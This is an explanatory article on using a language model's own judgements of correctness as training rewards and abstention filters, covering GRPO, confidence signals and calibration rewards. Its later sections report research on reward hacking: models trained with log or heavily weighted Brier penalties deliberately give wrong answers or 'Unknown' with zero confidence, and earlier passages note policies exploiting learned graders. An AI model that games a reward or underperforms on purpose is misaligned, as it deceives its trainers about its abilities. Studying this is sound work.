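# Self-verification in place of outcome rewards: training and selective prediction with a language model's own judgements

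## Outcome rewards, self-made rewards and the option to abstain

Self-verification is a procedure in which a language model judges whether its own answer is correct. The judgement may be a yes or no, or a number such as 0.8 for how likely the answer is to be right. During training, developers can use this judgement as the reward instead of comparing the answer with an answer key. After training, they can use it as a filter, so that a system gives the answers the model judges correct and withholds the others. Both uses are attractive because answer keys cost money and don't exist for many questions. It is less clear whether either use removes the need for correct answers, because developers tend to need them for other steps, such as choosing the minimum score an answer must have to be accepted.

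### Training against an answer key

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on the current situation. Here the actions are the possible next tokens, and the situation is the question plus the text so far. Drawing tokens from those probabilities until the answer ends produces one *sampled response*. Another response to the same question may have different reasoning and a different final answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a high reward become more probable. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a common arrangement in which the reward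 is zero until the answer is complete.

An *outcome reward* comes from comparing the final answer with something outside the model: a reference answer, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a simple rule compared it with the reference. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning, yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek kept neural reward models (networks that learn to predict a grade) out of this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, a risk that is also relevant when a model grades itself.

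A reward of 1 carries little information if the model gets the question right nearly every time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, therefore compares responses with one another. The trainer samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

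Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its *group-relative advantage*. A positive advantage raises the probability of that response and a negative one lowers it. If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the responses provide no training signal.

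The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and removed it. A group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing under either version.

Groups in which every response earns the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that if the model solves a question with probability $p$, all $G$ responses earn the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates for a small Llama model, and found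 that 44% of the problems would yield no update with eight responses per problem, and 17% would yield none even with 64.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the rewards reflect the truth. They may come from an answer key, a vote among the responses or the model's own judgement. This makes it easy to replace an outcome reward with a *pseudo-reward*, which the trainer computes from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

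### Why outcome labels run short

A *label* here is a correct answer or a judgement of correctness from a source outside the model. Labels are scarce, most obviously because of the labour involved. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that reference answers take a lot of work to construct, especially in specialised fields, where few people have the expertise. They also note that the programs that compare an answer with its reference make mistakes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add that labels become harder to get as models reach or surpass the level of human experts, because fewer people can then supply a reliable answer.

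Some tasks have no answer key. DeepSeek, for example, found no reliable rule for grading writing. For such tasks, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, because a policy can find ways to exploit a learned grader.

A less obvious cause, which follows from the zero advantages above, is that labels become less useful as a model improves. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 open mathematics problems, all with reference answers, and sampled eight responses to each from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong responses. The model failed 6.3% of them every time and solved the other 81.5% every time. In a controlled comparison, training on 862 mixed problems beat training on 6,922 problems that kept the corpus's full spread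 of difficulty. A large set of labels can therefore be nearly useless to a strong model, and the labels it still needs are for harder problems, where they cost the most.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

Using a model's own output to fill the gap is an older idea than language models. He et al. trace it to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004, is one early example. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the method penalises spread-out predictions on unlabelled examples, which tends to move the boundary between categories into regions where few examples lie. Pseudo-labelling, which Lee described in 2013, trains the classifier on the category it already rates most probable, as though a person had supplied that label. Both methods assume that confident predictions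 tend to be correct. They also normally relied on a modest set of labelled examples to teach the classifier its categories.

The language-model versions date from 2022. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question and returned the most frequent final answer. The rationale was that different correct lines of reasoning should reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 56.5% with a single response to 74.4%. The method needs no answer key or training, but the prompt for the arithmetic tasks included eight worked examples written by people.

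In the same month Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own reasoning for thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. STaR is an early and often-cited case of self-improvement. It removes the need for people to write out thousands of explanations, but it still needs a dataset with the right answer to every training question.

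Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, went further and trained without reference answers. They fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on its own high-agreement solutions to unlabelled questions, and its GSM8K score rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. By 2025, majority voting was being used as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the procedure described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model samples several responses to a question, the most frequent answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the method TTRL to the same idea, describing it as self-consistency turned into a training signal for GRPO.

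### What a verdict is worth

A verifier accepts or rejects answers, and it can be a separate program or the same model that wrote them. For example, a model might answer 1,000 problems and get 600 right, and its verifier might accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Withheld | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

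The 90% is the *true-positive rate*, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. The 30% is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Coverage* is the share of all answers that it accepts, 660 out of 1,000 or 66%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, 540 out of 660 or 82%, and the remaining 18% is the *selective risk*. Withholding about a third of the answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 18%, but 60 of the withheld answers are correct.

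Precision depends on the model as well as on the verifier. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so acceptance triples the odds to 4.5, a probability of 82%. With the same acceptance rates, precision would be lower on harder problems, where the odds start lower.

Usually the verifier produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a *verdict*. Two properties of the score matter, discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The yes-or-no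 verdicts in the table give 0.80, with ties counting as half. *Calibration* is how closely the score matches the proportion of answers that are right. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

A score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. A verifier that gives each of the 1,000 answers a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them are right, but it is useless for choosing among them. Halving every score of a verifier that ranks answers very well leaves its ranking unchanged but ruins its calibration.

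### One score, two uses

Wang and colleagues found that the share of responses agreeing with the answer that won their vote rose with accuracy on GSM8K, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer. They also suggested using self-consistency to produce better fine-tuning data. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes later self-training work as an attempt to transfer the gains from selecting among answers at inference time to the model's parameters.

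The verifier in the table can be used in both deployment and training. In deployment it determines which answers users receive, so they get 660 answers, 120 of them wrong. In training it determines which responses are reinforced, so 660 responses receive a reward of 1, including the same 120 wrong ones, while 60 right ones receive nothing. Each error in deployment affects only one answer, but a wrong answer that receives an above-average reward in training becomes more probable the next time the model is given the question. Because the model uses the same parameters to write and judge answers, the update can also change how it judges.

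The two roles also require different comparisons. Abstention compares answers across questions, since the system has to decide which questions to leave unanswered, while GRPO compares only responses to the same question. A score that identifies hard questions but gives every response to a question the same value can therefore help with abstaining, but it provides no training signal in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean leaves zero. Agreement is one such score. If 30 of 40 responses reach the same answer, agreement is 75% for the whole question. Training on it requires a further step, which rewards each response according to whether it gives the majority answer.

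### Which labels disappear, and which only move?

Anyone can compute the coverage in the table by counting the accepted answers, but all the other figures require knowing which 600 answers were right. So do AUROC and calibration. A developer can therefore run a self-verifying system without labels, but needs some labelled examples to measure its reliability or to support a promise such as "at most 18% of the accepted answers are wrong".

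A method that claims to need no outcome labels may eliminate some labels and only move others to a different step. The reduction can be large. Yang and colleagues report training configurations that beat fully supervised ones with 10% of the labels. But when their selection procedure starts from questions without answers, it still needs labels to sort them, even though many of those questions need no label for the reward. It ranks the questions by the model's uncertainty, has people annotate a small sample from across the ranking, and uses those annotations to set thresholds. The thresholds determine which questions to discard, which to train on with self-made supervision and which to send for annotation.

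*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses pseudo-labels for most questions and buys true labels for a few critical ones. The critical questions are hard to find because the paper's measure of how far a true label would change the advantages cannot be computed directly without that label. Lu and colleagues instead used stronger "teacher" models to expand 340 expert-curated finance problems into more than 14,000 training problems. The teacher models wrote, solved and checked the new problems.

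*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier mechanically checks whether a program meets a formal specification, so no learned grader was needed. But the verifier checks only what the specification states, so whoever writes the specification in effect designs the reward. The first run reached a success rate of 53.9% on held-out problems. After the researchers filtered for specifications that were faithful to the task, revealed little of the solution and were not trivial, single-turn training ended at 9.7%. Part of that drop may be because the remaining problems were harder, but a good share of the first figure probably depended on specifications that required too little or revealed too much.

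## How a model's judgement of its own answer is turned into a number

A system needs a score before it can accept or reject an answer. To get one, developers can reuse the probabilities the model computed while writing, compare several of its answers, or ask it whether an answer is right. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which wrong answers they miss.

### Certainty in the tokens

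Let $y_t$ be the token that a model writes at step $t$ of its response to question $x$, and $p_t(j)$ the probability that it gave to token $j$ at that step, out of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The *sequence log-probability* adds up the logarithms for the $n$ tokens that it actually wrote:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Token log-probabilities are never above zero, so long responses tend to have low sums. A 50-token response in which every token had probability 0.8 has a sum of −11.2, while a 200-token response in which every token had probability 0.9 has a sum of −21.1. The short response ranks first even though the model gave each token in the long one a higher probability. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, reverses the order, since the average is −0.22 for the short response and −0.11 for the long one. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts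 a text, is the exponential of the negative average, so ranking responses by lowest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by highest average.

Other measures use the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the model did not write:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_t(j)\log p_t(j), \qquad C_t = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big), \qquad G_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy. $C_t$ is *self-certainty*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from a uniform distribution, which gives every token the probability $1/V$, to the model's distribution. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed it in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* as a way to choose among responses. $G_t$ is the gap between the probabilities of the most probable token and the runner-up. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues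 (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, prefer this gap to the top token's probability because it takes the nearest alternative into account. They average it over the tokens of the final answer only, whereas entropy and self-certainty are usually averaged over the whole response.

It's tempting to treat these measures as interchangeable, but they can disagree about a single token. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and compare two distributions that both give the top token 0.70:

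| | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The second distribution is more certain by both entropy and self-certainty, because it almost rules out two tokens. The first is more certain by the gap between the top two probabilities, because its most likely token is well ahead of the next. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

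All of these take almost no extra compute once a response exists. Van Niekerk and colleagues use more because they need several responses to rank. They generate one response from each of the ten most probable first tokens, then append "So the answer is" to each so that the model restates its answer and they can locate it in the text.

The main weakness is that a model can be certain of a fluent response that is wrong. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Perplexity did not clearly separate right responses from wrong ones. It also scored some responses highly that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Self-certainty did better on both counts, but choosing the most self-certain of the 64 responses gave 56.7% accuracy, against 63.4% for a plain majority vote.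 A vote weighted by self-certainty rank reached 64.1%. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where no two responses match and a majority vote is therefore impossible. It may also suit single steps better than whole solutions. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) uses it to choose each reasoning step from several candidates, and in several cases this equalled or beat voting for a similar number of tokens.

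Using the same measures as rewards makes their biases obvious. He et al. found that rewarding raw probability drove a model towards very short answers and that rewarding low entropy drove it towards repetition.

### Agreement among samples

The vote share of answer $a$ among $N$ sampled responses is

$$v(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match. The cost is $N$ full responses instead of one. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the response's length-normalised probability, and accuracy hardly changed.

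Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. That is simple for numbers, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, and a separate, smaller model makes that decision. *Semantic entropy* then measures how spread out the clusters are. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets it out, the first step is to rescale the sequence probabilities of the sampled responses so that they sum to 1, giving $\bar p(y_i)$ for response $i$. Each cluster $C_k$ gets the total for its members, and the score is the entropy of those totals:

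$$P(C_k) = \sum_{i \in C_k} \bar p(y_i), \qquad SE = -\sum_k P(C_k)\log P(C_k)$$

A low value means that most of the probability is on one meaning.

The clustering step sometimes separates answers that belong together. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which two correct descriptions fail the two-way test because one mentions an extra detail or puts the facts in a different order. The model then looks less certain than it is. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with the average similarity between all pairs of responses. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes another alternative, kernel language entropy, which computes an entropy from a graph of how similar the responses are. Sampling temperature also affects the result. *Semantic Uncertainty* found that at a high temperature,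 which makes unlikely tokens more common, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the prompt, and clustering them gave little information about accuracy.

Rewording the question is a stricter test of agreement. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, samples one batch of answers to the original question and another to a paraphrase, then gives a response one point for matching the majority in each batch. This requires roughly twice as much sampling. It can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not an error that the model makes however the question is worded.

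### Asking for a verdict

A developer can also show the model its answer and ask whether the answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt gave the question and a proposed answer, then offered "(A) True" and "(B) False". They read the probability the model gave to option (A), which they called *P(True)*, so the model did not need to write a reply.

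Phalod computes it from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If $\ell_T$ is the logit for "True" and $\ell_F$ the logit for "False", each pooled over variants such as capital letters, then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T} + e^{\ell_F}}$$

A difference of 0.4 between the logits gives a score of 0.60, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Getting this score takes little extra computation. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that it adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, since the model has already processed the response, which is typically hundreds of tokens long.

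Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Each example must show whether its answer is right, so this version of the method needs a few labels.

The same experiments showed that models have some difficulty judging their own answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judging model. One explanation in the paper is that a model's own samples lie close to the boundary of what it judges valid. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and multi-step arithmetic. This method requires generating five responses and makes P(True) partly a measure of agreement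 among the samples.

The wording of the request also matters. When Phalod rephrased the check as an audit, AUROC for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

In the simplest variant, *stated confidence*, the model writes its confidence as a phrase or a number from 0 to 100. This takes about as much compute as P(True) and works when a developer can see the model's text but not its probabilities. However, the number is generated like any other text and can be badly wrong. One small model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and rated the correctness of that answer 8 out of 9, while an outside judge rated it 1.

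### One problem, three rankings

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving A five times, B twice and C once. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that all responses with the same answer have the same length and scores.

| Answer | Vote share | P(True) | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 0.55 | 120 | −24 | −0.20 |
| B | 25% | 0.85 | 60 | −18 | −0.30 |
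| C | 12.5% | 0.30 | 200 | −50 | −0.25 |

The vote picks A and P(True) picks B. Log-probability picks B if the developer sums it over the tokens and A if the developer averages it. The table is consistent with at least two explanations. A may come from a misreading that the model often makes while solving the problem and partly detects when it rechecks the answer, or A may be right and B a short, plausible mistake.

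Taubenfeld and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by weighting each vote with $e^{c_i/T}$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in response $i$ and $T$ controls how much confidence counts. With P(True) as the confidence and $T = 0.5$, A beats B by 15.0 to 10.9. With $T = 0.2$, B wins by 140 to 78. The choice of $T$ changes the answer here, and they tuned it for each model and method on a held-out tenth of their questions, which requires labels. Without the normalisation step that uses $T$, weighting by P(True) still helped, but it needed only 32% fewer responses than a plain vote, compared with 46% fewer with normalisation.

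They also tested directly how well each signal separates right from wrong responses to the same question. Across nine models and four benchmarks, with 30 responses per question, they counted how often the right response in a right–wrong pair had the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Signal | Pairs ranked correctly | Calibration error | Responses saved against a plain vote |
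|---|---|---|---|
| Stated yes or no | 52.2% | 0.005 | 10% |
| Stated 0–100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal was the worst at ranking, since a score can be well calibrated just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Even P(True) ranked nearly four in ten pairs incorrectly, so these signals are more useful for weighting a vote than for replacing it.

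### A written check, or one more token

With P(True), the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. A developer can instead have it write $M$ critiques of the solution, each ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and use the share of "correct" verdicts as the score. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LaSeR* that separate verifiers that reason this way have outperformed ones that only output a number. They also note that having the same model write a solution and then check it doubles the computation per sample. Running several checks increases it further.

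Averaging several checks removes some of the noise. If the model would approve a solution 70% of the time, a single check returns either 0 or 1, while the average of eight checks is typically within about 0.16 of 0.7. But the average converges on the model's own approval rate, which may be high for a wrong solution whose error looks convincing.

*LaSeR* goes the other way and reduces the check to a single token. When the solution is complete, the method looks at the probability that the model gives to one particular unused token, $z$, coming next. The score is

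$$r_s = \beta\,\big(\log p(z \mid x, y) - c\big)$$

For two of the three models in the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $c$ is −23, which is about the log-probability of $z$ before training. If training raises that log-probability to −13, the score goes from 0 to 1. The probability of $z$ is still only about two in a million, so the change barely affects the model's ordinary writing. Computing the score takes at most one extra token.

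The score takes little compute at inference, but training it requires a large number of labels. Before training, the log-probability of $z$ is almost the same for every problem and solution, so it carries practically no information about correctness. Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore trained the score to match outcome rewards. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones) of 77.6 over five mathematics benchmarks. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 76.8 on the same solutions. With ordinary outcome-reward training instead, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.8 when prompted to verify its solutions. The trained score favours short solutions. This often helps in mathematics, where wrong solutions tend to be longer, but it lowers the scores of correct solutions that are long.

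### How much a base model can already do

A model has to learn the last-token score from labels. Other evidence suggests that a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, can already evaluate its answers to some extent.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration using vote shares. They sampled many responses per question, used another strong language model to reduce each one to a short answer, and compared the most frequent answer's share of the responses with its accuracy. Although nobody had trained them for calibration, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, across four datasets and sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

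The proposed explanation is that training a base model to predict text also calibrates it. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer to certain questions a probability of 70% but is right on only 60% of them. It would predict text better if it lowered the probability of every phrasing of that answer, so training should already have made this change, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts answering. The theory therefore predicts that calibration can fail when the model reasons step by step, since it may be unable to predict where the reasoning will lead. The experiments supported this prediction and also showed that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration. Most deployed models have had such training and reason before they answer, which limits the practical value of the result.

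Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that self-evaluation needs to be elicited more than taught. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples of the format and had it answer open-ended prompts, then rate each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answers. They measured agreement as $(1 - \text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average absolute difference between the two sets of ratings. Before any training, the base model scored 0.63 on one benchmark and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others. On the first benchmark, GPT-5.4's rating was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random.

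The scores show some ability, but probably less than they appear to, because those baselines are easy to beat. A model that was off by exactly two points every time would score 0.60. According to the paper, the judge's ratings were mostly mid-range, so always guessing the five most common digits would beat 50% without looking at the answer.

The training results are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues alternated two phases for 15 cycles. In the first phase, reinforcement learning rewarded both good answers and accurate self-ratings. In the second, the model trained on GPT-5.4's actual ratings, and only the rating tokens contributed to the update. Agreement on the first benchmark rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while a comparison method that used only the reinforcement learning phase reached 0.68 with about 31 times as many prompts. A Llama model improved from 0.50 to 0.75. The methods ranked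 in the same order when Claude and Gemini models did the judging, so the Qwen and Llama models had learned more than how one particular judge rates answers.

The procedure used only 160 prompts, but the model wrote eight responses to each one on each of 15 passes, so GPT-5.4 may have rated as many as 19,200 responses. When human-scored reference answers were available, GPT-5.4 also received them as a guide. The target was always another model's rating, which on open-ended prompts is not the same as correctness.

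### The same parameters throughout

All these signals come from the same parameters that produced the answer. If a model has learned a false claim in training, it is likely to give that claim a high probability, repeat it across samples and label it correct when prompted to check it.

Any inside knowledge a model has of its own reliability is probably slight. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to a general-knowledge test were right, both their own answers and each other's. Neither had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage when they trained two models of similar ability to predict which questions they could answer. A different model of similar ability could therefore check the answers about as well, with less risk of sharing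 the original mistake. Signals from the same model can also share a mistake, so if A had led on all three signals in the worked problem, that would have been weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checkers.

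## Training the judgement to be calibrated, and the labels this takes

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy if the trainer has something to compare that confidence with, usually an answer key. The trainer marks each answer right or wrong, then rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Some reasonable-looking reward formulas teach a model to exaggerate its confidence, and others teach it to give wrong answers even when it could give right ones.

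### Penalties that are lowest for an honest number

A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. Let $q$ be the confidence and $z$ the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability of being right gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared gap $(q-z)^2$. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

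$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is the same whatever the model states, and the first is zero only when $q = p$.

The absolute difference $|q-z|$ is not a proper score. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it states 0.6 and 0.40 if it states 1, so overstating its confidence lowers its expected penalty. The logarithmic score, $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is proper but has no upper limit. For example, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.001 gets a penalty of 6.9.

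### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

For a model that is right 60% of the time, the sums come out like this:

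| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general the average is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. An honest model has $q = p$, so it averages $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same reward from a different starting point. They imagined a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least $t$ confident. At first they put $t$ in the prompt and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so that at $t = 0.8$ a wrong answer loses 4 points. But the refusal rate hardly changed with $t$, and the model refused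 too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence, used a simple rule to decide when to abstain, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is $2qz - q^2$, which is RLCR's reward multiplied out. RLCR can therefore be read as training for a user whose tolerance for mistakes is unknown.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness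 alone, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On mathematics, after training on 15,000 problems, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26, and accuracy was again almost the same.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from discussing uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the discussion. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Averaged over six other datasets, the HotpotQA-trained model had an ECE of 0.21, which is lower than the untrained model's 0.40 but still large. On mathematics, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict correctness matched RLCR's ECE and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78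 against 0.67.

### When giving up pays

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model can avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. A real attempt with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24, even when the model correctly states its confidence as 60%. The reward therefore also needs a correctness term large enough to make the attempt score higher than the nonsense. In RLCR it always is, since an attempt with probability $p$ of being right and a stated confidence of $p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, while nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

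With the logarithmic score, a model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the trainer subtracts the log penalty. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A larger reward for being right lowers that threshold but never to zero, because the penalty for a right answer with low confidence has no limit. Damani and colleagues therefore require a *bounded* scoring rule, whose penalty a large enough correctness reward can always outweigh.

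Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do find this loophole, which they call confidence reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
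| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of success is below 50%, so a bounded rule can also fail if it is weighted too heavily. The relative losses are largest on hard questions, as expected if the model abandons questions it is likely to get wrong. Some of the trained models' responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

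The loophole doesn't always lead to hacking. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on Big-Math, but it drove accuracy to practically zero on DeepMath-103K, another mathematics dataset. When Tan and colleagues scaled the log penalty down to about a fifth, which leaves an incentive to give up only on nearly hopeless questions, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Passing their test for safety doesn't guarantee good results either, because training may never reach a reward's optimum, even when that optimum is the right one. Training with one reward that passed the test reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions, against 53.1% for correctness alone.

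### Confidence stuck at a few high values

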